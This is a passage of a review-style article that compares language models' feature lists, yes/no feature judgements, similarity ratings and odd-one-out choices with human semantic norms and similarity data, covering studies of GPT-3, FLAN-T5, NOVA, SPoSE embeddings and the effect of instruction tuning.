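Most of what GPT-3's lists captured about similarity was therefore also in the CSLB lists, and GPT-3's lists covered nearly everything that the McRae lists captured. GPT-3 is therefore unlikely to have done well by picking up on something quite different from what people report. But the lists may still contain different features, because a list that separates birds from tools by wings and handles can yield much the same cosine similarities as one that separates them by eggs and steel.

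Much of the overlap may also come from broad categories. GPT-3's lists separated categories such as birds, fruits and vehicles at least as clearly as the human norms did, except for clothing. Among 45 land animals, GPT-3's lists grouped farm animals together, while in CSLB the dangerous animals were closer to each other. Repeating the variance partitioning within a single category would have tested whether the agreement extends to these finer distinctions.

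The study supports the predictive claim with far less human data than Bhatia and Richie used. Each run needed three human lists, so the 30 runs used at most 90 lists in total, although GPT-3's training text may also have included published norms.

### How often a model's answers are wrong

Hansen and Hebart saw no obvious errors in the five most frequent features of several concepts, but they didn't measure how many of the features were true. Comparing the lists with human norms wouldn't have shown this, because norms leave out many true features, as Derby and colleagues had also noted. *Human-Machine Cooperation for Semantic Feature Listing* (Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers, 2023) does report that GPT-3 gave some plainly wrong answers, including that alligators are not green and that they can be used to suck up dust.

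To measure errors properly, researchers need a human answer for every combination of concept and feature. The Leuven norms provide this within each domain, so Mukherjee and colleagues put the same questions to FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model with 11 billion weights. The questions covered 129 animals with 764 features and 166 artefacts with 1,262 features. The researchers counted a feature as true of a concept only if all four human raters had accepted it.

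If the model says yes to a true feature, that is a hit, and if it says yes to any other feature, that is a false alarm. The measure of agreement is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A model with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2. A model that says yes at random has a d′ of 0 however often it says yes, because its two rates are equal.

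*Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* reports that the model had a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 19% for animals (d′ = 1.48), and 77% and 11% for artefacts (d′ = 2.10). Some of these false alarms occurred because a feature counted as false even if three of the four raters had accepted it. When only features that all four had rejected counted as false, the false-alarm rate fell to 13% for animals and 5% for artefacts.

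Even at these rates, a list can contain many errors, because most features are false of most things. Suppose 100 of the 764 animal features are true of a particular animal. At the first pair of rates, FLAN-T5 would accept 70 of those and about 126 of the other 664, so most of the features on its list would be ones that not all the raters had accepted.

Both FLAN-T5 and the human raters made errors. FLAN-T5 answered that a horse does not have eyes, and it could not identify which artefacts people buy at Gamma and Brico, two hardware chains familiar to the Dutch-speaking participants. The human table wrongly lists a dog as unable to become dirty and "is not eaten" as false of a car. The researchers also count FLAN-T5's answer that a rooster does not lay eggs as a clear failure, but roosters are male, so the error is in the human table. The hit and false-alarm rates therefore measure agreement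 with four people, and FLAN-T5's real error rate is probably somewhat lower than these rates suggest.

### Correcting a model with human data

Mukherjee and colleagues also found a way to repair some of the errors. Features tend to occur together, so a table with 764 features contains far fewer than 764 independent pieces of information. The researchers used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to summarise the human table as ten patterns of features, so that each animal's row is approximately a weighted sum of these patterns.

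For a new animal, they took FLAN-T5's 764 yes/no answers, found the ten weights that best fitted them, and used those weights to rebuild the whole row. If FLAN-T5 gets most of a horse's features right but wrongly answers "no" for eyes, the fitted weights will still resemble those of other mammals. The rebuilt row is then likely to include eyes, because mammals' features tend to occur together with eyes in the human table.

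The researchers tested the correction by leaving out one concept at a time and predicting its features from the rest. The correction clearly raised d′ for animals and raised it less for artefacts, where FLAN-T5 was already more accurate. It still helped when they withheld up to 70% of the human data, so people might need to judge only about a third of a large table.

The correction is useful for making norms, but it makes it harder to compare models with people. The corrected rows follow patterns fitted to human answers, so when they agree with people, some of that agreement comes from the human data. The correction would probably also do worst on exceptions. For example, a penguin has most of the features that go with flying, so a method that fills gaps by looking at similar animals could easily list it as able to fly.

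### Testing FLAN-T5's answers against similarity judgements

The Leuven raters never judged features across domains, such as whether a tiger has wheels or a pillow has fur. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* put these questions to the model too, bringing the total to 597,670. It then compared how well the human and machine tables predicted triplet judgements, in which people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a target.

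The two tables did equally well when one option was much closer to the target than the other, such as a sparrow and a hammer when the target was a robin. The human table did better when both options came from the target's own category, and FLAN-T5's table did better when both were far from the target.

That last result is partly an artefact of the questions the human raters answered. If the target is an animal and both options are tools, the human table contains almost no information for choosing between them. But FLAN-T5's answers also did better when both options came from the target's domain but not its category, as when people compared a robin with a trout and a lizard. In that case the raters had judged the relevant features. FLAN-T5 may have done better there because it accepted many broad features that the raters hadn't, such as "can be caught" and "is sometimes eaten by man", and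 these help in comparing animals that have little else in common.

Adding FLAN-T5's cross-domain answers to the human table produced a combined table that performed as well as the human table on close comparisons and as well as the machine table on distant comparisons.

### NOVA

In *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) built a larger set of norms along these lines, called NOVA. People supplied all the features, and the models only classified which other concepts each feature was true of.

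Fifty people recruited online typed features for up to 75 words each. The researchers merged phrases with nearly the same meaning, which left about 20,000 features, and drew a random sample of about 8,200. To find out which models they could trust, they had another 556 people judge 10,545 random pairings of a concept and a feature, with at least five people per pair. People disagreed on about 40% of the pairs, and the researchers tested the models on the 6,122 pairs where everyone agreed.

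GPT-4o performed best of any single model, but running it on more than six million pairs would have been expensive. FLAN-T5 was the best open model, though it accepted too many pairs. The researchers therefore ran FLAN-T5 on every pair and used GPT-4o to recheck only those that FLAN-T5 had accepted. Together, the two models reached a d′ above 3 on the unanimous pairs.

| | Human lists alone | NOVA |
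|---|---|---|
| Features per concept | about 20 | about 700 |
| Features true of only one concept | 78% | 5% |

Suresh and colleagues illustrate the difference with "has a long neck". People list this feature for giraffes, swans and little else, but when asked, most agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello also have long necks.

It is hard to tell how many of the 700 features are correct. The d′ above 3 applies only to pairs on which people were unanimous. The researchers drew the pairs at random, so many of the false ones were obviously false, such as an alligator having wheels. Models are more likely to err when a concept lacks a feature that similar concepts have. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested whether 22 older models, including BERT and GPT-2, gave a feature a higher probability for the right concept than for a wrong one. When the two concepts were similar, such as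 a zebra and a horse for "has striped patterns", accuracy was up to 25 percentage points lower than in easy cases. GPT-4o is far stronger than those models, but a random sample of pairs contains few such difficult cases.

If the models accepted only 2% of the roughly 7,500 features that are false of a typical concept, its list would contain 150 false features. FLAN-T5 accepted 534,010 pairs, or about 680 per concept, and people's own lists add about 20. Unless the average of 700 features per concept is very rough, GPT-4o's recheck can have rejected only a small share of the pairs FLAN-T5 accepted. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that false features may account for some of the added density.

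They then tested NOVA against human similarity judgements, using 1,424 triplets on which NOVA and the human lists on their own gave opposite answers. In one, NOVA placed an accordion closer to a flute than to a geyser, and the human lists did the reverse. Thirty-one students judged every triplet, and the majority agreed with NOVA on 86.2% of them and with the human lists on the other 13.8%. FastText, a set of static word vectors, agreed with the majority on 60.4%.

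This result is weaker evidence for NOVA than it appears. The researchers picked triplets on which the two sets disagreed, so 86.2% is not NOVA's accuracy on ordinary triplets. The human lists were also very sparse. Fifty people with up to 75 words each produce at most 3,750 lists, which is fewer than five per concept, compared with 30 in the McRae and CSLB norms, and the random sampling then dropped more than half of the features. The implausible placement of accordion closer to geyser than to flute is probably an accident of which few features the lists happened to share. NOVA clearly improves on human lists this sparse, but the experiment can't show that it improves on CSLB or the full Leuven table.

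### What people know but don't list

The obvious explanation for NOVA's advantage is that people know much more than they write down. Misra and colleagues point out that the CSLB norms list "can breathe" for only 6 of the 152 animals. They had gone through 521 of the CSLB concepts by hand to fill gaps like this.

When people list features, they tend to mention what sets a thing apart and skip what it shares with everything of its kind, so their lists make members of a broad group look less alike than people judge them to be. If people draw on this unlisted knowledge when they compare an accordion with a flute, a table that includes it should predict their choices better. On this explanation, the models have only answered millions of questions that people could have answered themselves.

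But added features can improve the prediction of similarity without being true, let alone known to people. If a model wrongly listed flying as a feature of penguins in the earlier table of robin, penguin and hammer, the cosine between robin and penguin would rise from 0.82 to 1, and the hammer would stand out by a wider margin. A model that gave every bird all the usual features of birds would make many errors, yet it would separate birds from tools more cleanly than a correct list. So GPT-3's lists could produce clear categories, and NOVA could succeed with accordions and flutes, even if many of the features were false.

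To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people to judge a sample of the features that the models added, then rebuild the table using only those that people confirm. If the advantage remained, it would be due to knowledge that people have but didn't list. The human check for NOVA sampled from all possible pairs, most of which the models rejected, so it provides little evidence about the pairs they accepted.

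The FLAN-T5 experiment comes closer to such a test, because people had judged every feature within a domain. Their answers predicted similarity better than the model's did within a category, where giving every bird the same features would not help. The model did better only for distant comparisons. Unlisted knowledge very likely explains a large part of NOVA's advantage, since people confirm many features that they don't list. But some of the advantage could come from errors shared by members of the same category, and nobody has measured how much.

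Like people, models can answer questions about things they leave out of their lists. Chlapanis and colleagues asked their 21 models to rate how strongly words relate to colour, emotion, time and other dimensions. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating but only 32% when listing properties. A list that differs from people's may therefore reflect what a model tends to mention more than what it would get right if asked. GPT-3's yes/no answers about a concept also might not match its human-looking list for that concept. A later study checked this with thirty tools and reptiles.

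## Whether a model's answers agree with each other across tasks

Suresh and colleagues gave GPT-3 three tasks about the same thirty tools and reptiles, and its answers agreed less across tasks than people's did. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), they suggest that people draw on a stable core of conceptual knowledge that language models may lack. That would count against the representational claim, because a model with one organisation of concepts should show much the same similarity structure whichever task researchers use. However, most of the disagreement came from one task, rating the similarity of pairs, and newer models do that task much better than GPT-3 did.

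### Three tasks on thirty concepts

The concepts came from the Leuven norms. Fifteen were tools, including a hammer, a chisel and a vacuum cleaner, and fifteen were reptiles and amphibians, including a cobra, a tortoise and a toad.

For the human feature data, the researchers used the Leuven table itself. They counted a feature as true of a concept if at least one of the four raters had accepted it, then computed the cosine between every pair of concepts. For the triplets, 18 American online workers each answered 200 questions about which of two words was more similar in meaning to a third. An algorithm represented the concepts as points whose distances fitted these choices as closely as possible. The points predicted 75% of the choices set aside for testing, which was also how often participants agreed with each other. For the pairwise ratings, ten American workers each rated all 435 pairs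 from 1 to 7.

GPT-3 did the same three tasks. It listed the features of each concept five times, which gave 580 different features after the researchers split up compound phrases. Some were odd, such as wings for an anvil. It then answered yes or no for all 17,400 combinations of a concept and a feature, judged the same triplets as the human participants, and rated every pair from 1 to 7. The researchers also gave the triplet and rating tasks to two open Google models, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2.

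### How well the estimates agreed

Suresh and colleagues calculated a squared Procrustes correlation for each pair of estimates. Like Procrustes R², it measures the share of variation in one estimate that the other explains.

| | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human features | – | 96% | 84% |
| Human triplets | 96% | – | 72% |
| GPT-3 features, after the yes/no questions | 89% | 78% | 89% |
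| GPT-3 triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| GPT-3 ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

The human estimates from the three tasks agreed well with each other, even though Belgian students had listed the features in Dutch about twenty years before Americans did the other two tasks. GPT-3's features and triplets also agreed well with the human estimates, but its ratings did not. Within GPT-3, features and triplets explained 72% of each other's variation, while ratings explained less than half of the variation in either.

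The FLAN models made cruder errors. FLAN-T5's ratings failed to separate tools from reptiles, and both models judged a shovel to be more similar to an alligator than to a spanner. FLAN-UL2 answered "Dangerous" when it was asked whether a caiman or a crocodile was more like a shovel.

The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This brought the models' estimates closer to people's, but it made answers more consistent across tasks in only some models, and their consistency never reached the level found in people.

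### The argument for a conceptual core

Suresh and colleagues attribute the difference to how people and transformers represent meaning. According to one family of theories about human memory, people rely on a core of knowledge that changes relatively little whether they name a hammer, list its features or compare it with an axe. That would explain why feature lists from Belgium predict the choices of American workers so well.

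A transformer has no obvious equivalent. Its vector for "hammer" depends on the surrounding words, so asking for features produces a different vector from asking for a rating. The researchers therefore doubt that a word has any meaning in such a model apart from its context. If words have no such meaning, a new question could change how the model organises its concepts, not only how it expresses them. They also mention a simpler possibility, that language models lack the sensory experience that helps people organise concepts.

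The argument from context is incomplete, because vectors can change without changing how similar the concepts are. If a new context shifted "hammer", "axe" and "cobra" by the same amount in the same direction, the distances between them would stay the same. Changes with context count against a common structure only if they move concepts relative to each other.

Changing the prompt shifts a model's word vectors to some extent. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 open models. They compared the vectors of about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt with those in prompts about, for example, the word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. No single direction accounted for more than about 15% of the variation in the shifts. Concrete words shifted in more uniform directions than abstract ones, so hammers and cobras should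 be among the less affected concepts.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that concepts have stable relations to one another, because different models arrange and shift them in similar ways. But a conceptual core requires a single model to be consistent across contexts, and this finding only shows that different models agree in the same context. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) comes closer, with evidence that concepts inferred from descriptions converge on a structure that doesn't depend on context.

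### Where GPT-3's disagreement came from

The published figures point to a more specific problem than a missing core. The conclusions below come from an analysis of those figures, and the researchers did not draw them.

GPT-3's features explained 89% of the variation in people's pairwise ratings, slightly more than people's own features did (84%). Its yes/no answers therefore contained enough information to rate the pairs much as people do, yet its own ratings were poor. This suggests that it had trouble turning the information into a number. A person who rates 435 pairs can settle on how different two things must be to get a 2 instead of a 3, but each GPT-3 prompt contained only one pair, with nothing to compare it to. Averaging the human ratings over ten people probably explains little of the gap, because those people agreed so closely (a reliability of 0.98).

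This doesn't rescue the representational claim for GPT-3, because whatever organisation of concepts the model had didn't drive its ratings very well.

Without the ratings, only the 72% agreement between GPT-3's features and triplets is left. People reached 96% on the same two tasks, so GPT-3 was still clearly less coherent. Suresh and colleagues write that no two model estimates were as coherent as the human ones, although 72% equals the lowest human figure, which is for triplets and ratings. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) had already drawn the same conclusion from only two tasks in *Behavioral estimates of conceptual structure are robust across tasks in humans*.

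GPT-3's yes/no answers may account for part of the remaining gap. It said yes to 7,845 of the 17,400 combinations, or 45%. Suppose every feature applied only to tools or only to reptiles. Then half of the combinations would be false from the start, and GPT-3 would have accepted 90% of the others. Yet its features included ones as specific as injecting venom and having an engine. Some features do apply to both groups, such as being dangerous, but 45% still looks like a bias towards saying yes. (The human table was generous too, since one rater out of four was enough.)

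Such a bias could have improved GPT-3's match with people. It would blur the differences among reptiles but keep reptiles well apart from tools, and the human estimates mostly reflected the division between reptiles and tools. GPT-3's features also showed some finer groups, such as the turtle with the tortoise, but its 89% and people's 96% are weak evidence about such distinctions.

It would also help to know how closely GPT-3's answers agreed when it repeated a task. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) gives such figures for five later models, which rated the meanings of 766 words five times with identical prompts. The correlations between repetitions ranged from 0.75 for DeepSeek-v3 to 0.89 for GPT-4o, so one run explained between 56% and 79% of the variation in another. By comparison, 72% between two different tasks looks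 respectable. The comparison is rough, however, because an embedding fitted to thousands of choices averages out much of the noise in single answers.

### Pairwise ratings by newer models

*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) cites the 2023 result as a fundamental difference between people and language models. But the result came from GPT-3 and the FLAN models, and models have since become much better at the task GPT-3 did worst on.

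In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked about twenty models to rate how related pairs of words were, from 0 to 100. Eight people had already rated how related the 67 words were to each other. The words included names for people, animals, natural objects and artefacts. Each model rated every pair under 24 invented identities, such as "Ms. Olson", and the researchers averaged the results. The table shows rank correlations between the average human ratings and those of some of the models, with the cosines of GloVe's static word vectors for comparison.

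| | All pairs | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| GloVe | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

GPT-3.5 did worse than GloVe, despite being far more capable. This fits the suggestion that early models had more trouble with giving ratings than with the concepts. GPT-3.5's score also depended on the prompt. It rose to 0.52 when the researchers removed the invented names, while GPT-5-mini's score hardly changed. Newer models usually did better, but GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

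The models' remaining differences from people were mostly in comparisons between categories. People rated eyes, ears and fingers as related to most animals, presumably because animals have them, but the models mostly didn't. This difference could not have shown up with the tools and reptiles, because they have few relations of that kind.

The human average is imprecise because it comes from only eight people. The median correlation between pairs of them was 0.50. By the standard formula for combining raters, the average of eight such people would correlate at about 0.89 with the average of another eight. GPT-5-mini's 0.78 is below that, but not by much. The simulated participants, by contrast, gave nearly identical ratings. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, GPT-5-mini's simulated participants scored 0.95 and the eight people scored 0.49.

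The study also includes a partial test of coherence, using 55 of the objects. People's ratings of the words correlated at 0.73 with distances based on odd-one-out choices about photographs in THINGS, even though the task and the people differed. GPT-5-mini's ratings of the words correlated at only 0.625 with its own ratings of THINGS photographs. Weak image processing may explain this, since models' ratings were generally closer to people's when the models first described the photographs and then rated the descriptions.

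Ogg and colleagues didn't collect feature lists or triplets from the models, so their results can't show whether a newer model's answers would agree across all three tasks. The results do show that not all language models give poor pairwise ratings.

### Do answers match the vectors inside the model?

Researchers can compare an open-weight model's answers with its hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for eight models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using 5,000 common nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

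The researchers used two tasks. In forced choice, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. The 313 trials for each noun covered every other noun once. In free association, the model wrote five words in response to each noun, 126 times per noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar answers. They then correlated these similarities with the cosines between the nouns' hidden states.

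| Compared with a model's hidden states | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its forced choices | 0.43 |
| Its free associations | 0.18 |
| FastText static word vectors | 0.20 |
| Average hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |

A model's choices therefore reveal part of its internal similarity structure, but other models' vectors reveal much more. When the researchers predicted hidden-state similarities from FastText, BERT and the other models, adding the model's own forced choices increased the explained variation by only about 2 percentage points. But these averages cover every layer, including layers that may have little to do with the answers. The correlation for forced choice also depended on the text around the noun. It was 0.46 when the noun appeared in the task instructions and 0.35 when the researchers averaged over ordinary sentences.

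Forced choices matched the models' hidden states much better than free associations from the same models did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the data. Forced choices all come from the same 5,000 nouns, so the answers for different nouns overlap a lot, whereas free associations can be any word and overlap little. GPT-3's raw feature lists were also sparse, with only 786 of the 17,400 cells filled before the yes/no questions, and they matched the human estimates less well than the completed table did. So two tasks can disagree because one gives sparse data, even if both draw on the same core structure.

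Small models can also fail to express similarities that are present in their vectors. Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, tested 32 open models on 2,539 word triplets, comparing each choice with that of the human majority. They took one choice from the cosines between hidden states and, for models trained to follow instructions, another from the written answer. These are the results for one family of models:

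| Qwen 2.5, by number of weights | Hidden states | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 80% | 44% |
| 1.5 billion | 78% | 57% |
| 3 billion | 79% | 70% |
| 7 billion | 79% | 79% |

People agreed with the majority 82% of the time on average. The researchers used whichever layer agreed best with people, which favours the hidden states, but that can hardly explain a gap of 36 percentage points in the smallest model. GPT-3 was far larger than any of these models, so size can't be the reason for its poor ratings. Still, the results show that a model can give wrong answers about similarity even when it has the relevant structure.

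All of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the hidden states caused the answers. Schiekiera and colleagues acknowledge that their own results are correlational.

### Coherence beyond tools and reptiles

Newer models can give closely matching answers across different kinds of question, at least about emotions. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), eight models and 72 people rated imagined situations covering 15 emotions on 17 dimensions, such as how pleasant the situation was or how much effort it took. When a model was asked which dimension distinguishes two emotions, its answer closely matched the dimension that separated them in its ratings. The emotions were also far easier to tell apart from a model's ratings than from people's.

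The models in this study separated different emotions more than people did, and treated situations involving the same emotion as more alike. This suggests that tidier categories are not always closer to people's. It doesn't overturn the result for tools and reptiles, because people differ far more about emotions than about objects such as hammers.

A stronger test of the conceptual core would give one current model and one group of people all three tasks, with concepts from many categories and several wordings of each question. If the model's answers agreed much less across tasks than across wordings of the same task, its similarity structure would probably depend on the task. If agreement were about equal in both cases, there would be little reason to attribute the disagreement across tasks to a missing core. Studdiford and colleagues later tested far more models (77), but used only triplets.

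## Odd-one-out judgements on everyday objects

Triplet judgements suit very large experiments because people need only about three seconds for each choice and a model can make millions. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) collected 4.7 million choices from models about the 1,854 THINGS objects, roughly as many as people had made. The dimensions behind the models' choices looked much like those behind people's. Studdiford and colleagues later compared 77 models and found that the ones trained to follow instructions matched people best. Both studies rely on the models' answers, however, and these can depend on how the models are tested. Another experiment found that letting a model reason before it answers can raise its agreement with people by 18 percentage points.

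### From millions of choices to a few dozen dimensions

A single choice contains very little information. If someone picks the hammer out of robin, penguin and hammer, we learn only that the robin and the penguin seemed most alike. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) introduced sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), a method that fits an embedding to many such choices.

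Each number in the embedding stands for the degree to which the object has some property, such as being an animal. The numbers can be zero but not negative. The similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, which is the top half of the cosine formula. The probability that people keep objects i and j together and reject k is

P = e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(j,k)).

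Here is an example with three dimensions and invented values.

| | animal | flies | metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| penguin | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| aeroplane | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The robin and the penguin have a similarity of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and the hammer has a similarity of 0 with each. Since e^2.25 is about 9.5 and e^0 is 1, the probability that people pick the hammer as the odd one out is 9.5 / (9.5 + 1 + 1), or 83%. If an aeroplane replaces the hammer, its similarity with the robin is 1.5, and the probability that people pick it is 63%. The probability that they pick the penguin rises to 30%, because the robin and the aeroplane both fly. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a tomato, which people might pair with a lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because both can be thrown.

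In practice the numbers are unknown. The algorithm starts with random values and adjusts them to minimise

−Σ log P(choice) + λ Σ x,

where the first sum runs over all the choices people made and the second over all the numbers in the table. The first term is large when the embedding gives a low probability to what people chose. The second makes every number above zero costly, so a dimension survives only if it improves the predictions by more than it costs. The constant λ sets the price, and the researchers picked the value that best predicted choices they had set aside. (The 2019 paper prints the first term without its minus sign; *VICE* (2022) has the correct version.)

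The restrictions also help make the dimensions interpretable. Rotating the whole set of points leaves every similarity unchanged, so without restrictions, infinitely many sets of dimensions would fit equally well, and most would be meaningless mixtures. Requiring the numbers to be positive and few rules out most of these sets.

Zheng and colleagues fitted the method to about 1.45 million choices. It started with 90 dimensions and kept 49, and a typical object had values above zero on 14 of them. The embedding predicted 63.7% of new choices, against a ceiling of 67.3%. Runs from other random starts gave between 47 and 50 dimensions, and on average about 39 of these had a close match in any other run. The method doesn't name the dimensions, so researchers look at the objects with the highest values on each one and decide what they have in common.

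Hebart and colleagues obtained 66 dimensions from the full 4.7 million choices. Some of these, such as "plant-related" and "green", had been mixed together in the dimensions from the smaller dataset. Overall accuracy stayed at about 64%, but the larger dataset gave better predictions of similarity within categories.

The number of dimensions grew with the amount of data and depends on the method, so we can't conclude that people compare objects on exactly 66 dimensions. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) describes a different algorithm that predicted 63.97% of the same kind of choices with 35 dimensions, compared with 64.12% for the published 66.

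### What Du and colleagues found

Du and colleagues derived 66-dimensional embeddings from the choices of language models and multimodal models, which process images as well as text. The embeddings were stable and had interpretable dimensions, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human data. The embeddings also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond to bodies, faces and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are "not identical to human ones" but share fundamental similarities with them.

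According to China Daily (2025), when choosing the odd one out, people tended to combine visual features with meaning, while the models relied more on labels and abstract concepts. The multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's.

Models trained on text and images can make human-like odd-one-out choices without being trained on such choices. The claim that human-like concepts "emerge naturally" is fair if it means only this, but the results do not show that models arrive at these concepts independently. The training text consists largely of people describing, classifying and comparing things, so a model that groups objects as people do has probably learned much of this from them.

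Interpretable dimensions are also weaker evidence than they seem. SPoSE produces sparse, positive dimensions whatever choices it receives, and choices that consistently group animals with animals and food with food will produce an animal dimension and a food dimension. In a similar analysis, described in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, simulated choices by a neural network that processes images also yielded many interpretable dimensions, both visual and semantic. The fact that people's and models' embeddings both have 66 dimensions also means little, because that number depends heavily on the method.

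Much of the match with brain activity could likewise come from broad categories and object size alone. The regions involved respond to broad kinds of things, and Hebart and colleagues found that place-selective regions also respond more strongly to large objects than to small ones.

A follow-up study suggests that matching people's brain activity is different from matching their judgements. Du, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, had the multimodal model Qwen2-VL make 7.1 million odd-one-out choices about 2,180 emotional video clips. They had no human odd-one-out choices for comparison, so they simulated them from human ratings of the clips. The embedding from the model's choices predicted the brain activity of five people watching the clips better than embeddings based on the human ratings. The researchers think this is because rating scales distort what people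 feel. Another possible explanation is that Qwen2-VL processed the same videos that the people in the scanner watched, so its embedding could include visual content that emotion ratings leave out. Consistent with this, some of its advantage was in visual areas of the brain.

The text-only model Llama-3.1, which judged written captions of the clips, did worse than Qwen2-VL. The researchers take this as evidence for grounding, but Llama-3.1 may also have done worse because a caption contains much less information than a video. To separate the two explanations, they could have given Qwen2-VL the captions as well.

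### Judging photographs and judging names

Studdiford and colleagues gave their models only names, whereas the human THINGS choices were about photographs without any labels. (In the thirty-concept study, by contrast, Suresh and colleagues gave words to both people and models.)

A photograph shows an object's colour and shape, and also which meaning of its name is intended. The 128 concepts that Studdiford and colleagues used include a bow, a tank and a mouse. A person who sees a photograph of the tank sees an armoured vehicle, but a model that reads the word "tank" may partly treat it as a water container. They found that models matched people less well on concepts whose names have several meanings, as one would expect if this ambiguity were a problem.

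Zheng and colleagues tested how well word vectors for objects' names, derived from text, predict people's odd-one-out choices about photographs. The best vectors predicted 49% of choices. SPoSE predicted 64%, but it had an advantage because it was fitted to choices of the same kind. One set of the word vectors did as well as SPoSE at predicting which features from the CSLB norms an object has and at sorting objects into 23 categories. So the vectors contained a good deal of knowledge about the objects, but not about which parts of it people use when they compare pictures.

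Giving a model the photographs does not by itself close the gap. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) showed them to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model, and compared their answers with 453,642 human choices. Guessing would score 33%, and the estimated ceiling is about 69%.

| Qwen3-VL, by number of weights | Answering at once | Reasoning first | After training on human choices |
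|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41% | 53% | 57% |
| 8 billion | 40% | 52% | 57% |
| 30 billion | 37% | 55% | 56% |

The largest model did little better than guessing when it had to answer immediately. All three models scored below the 49% that Zheng and colleagues got from static word vectors, which use no pictures, though the test sets were different. Writing out reasoning first added 12 to 18 points without changing the models' weights, so the models must have had relevant knowledge that they failed to use when they answered immediately.

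The last column shows the effect of fine-tuning. For each human choice in the training data, E and colleagues removed the 66 dimensions one at a time to find which removal changed the predicted probability most. Another language model then wrote a justification based on that dimension, and Qwen3-VL was trained to produce the justification followed by the human choice. Fine-tuning raised scores by one to five points over reasoning without it. Telling the smallest model which dimension mattered, without any training, lowered its score from 53% to 49%.

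E and colleagues argue that their training teaches models why people choose as they do, but nobody asked the participants for their reasons. The researchers reconstructed the justifications using a statistical model, and they acknowledge that some contain factual errors.

Agreement on single choices can also differ considerably from agreement on the overall similarity structure. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL, reached the human answer by reasoning 57% of the time. On a subset of 48 objects, its similarity structure correlated with people's at 0.73. Pooling many choices averages out some of the errors, so the correlation can be this high even if the model and people disagree on many individual choices.

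### Which models match people best

Studdiford and colleagues tested open models with 100 million to 42 billion weights. They asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third, fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to the answers and computed its Procrustes R² with the human embedding. To check whether the choice of 128 concepts mattered, they collected 1.2 million triplets on all 1,854 objects from one of the best models and one of the worst, and the scores hardly changed.

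The scores ranged from 0.025 for GPT-J, released in 2021, to 0.492 for the 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5. The best open model therefore accounted for only about half of the variance in the human embedding.

Low scores are hard to interpret, because unrelated embeddings don't score zero. With 30 dimensions and only 128 points, some rotation will always make two sets of points fit a little. If the points were scattered at random and equally in every dimension, the expected R² would be about 0.17. The human points are spread less evenly, so the chance score is probably lower here, but a score of 0.1 may still mean very little.

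The high end also lacks a reference point, since nobody measured how closely the judgements of people who see only the names would match the photograph-based embedding. The match would probably be well below 1, because people's word ratings in the study by Ogg and colleagues were far from a perfect match for the THINGS choices.

Instruction tuning made the clearest difference (t = 5.11, so the average gap between tuned and untuned models was about five times its standard error). Many of the models came in both versions, and these are some of the pairs:

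| Model | Before tuning | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 0.18 | 0.10 |

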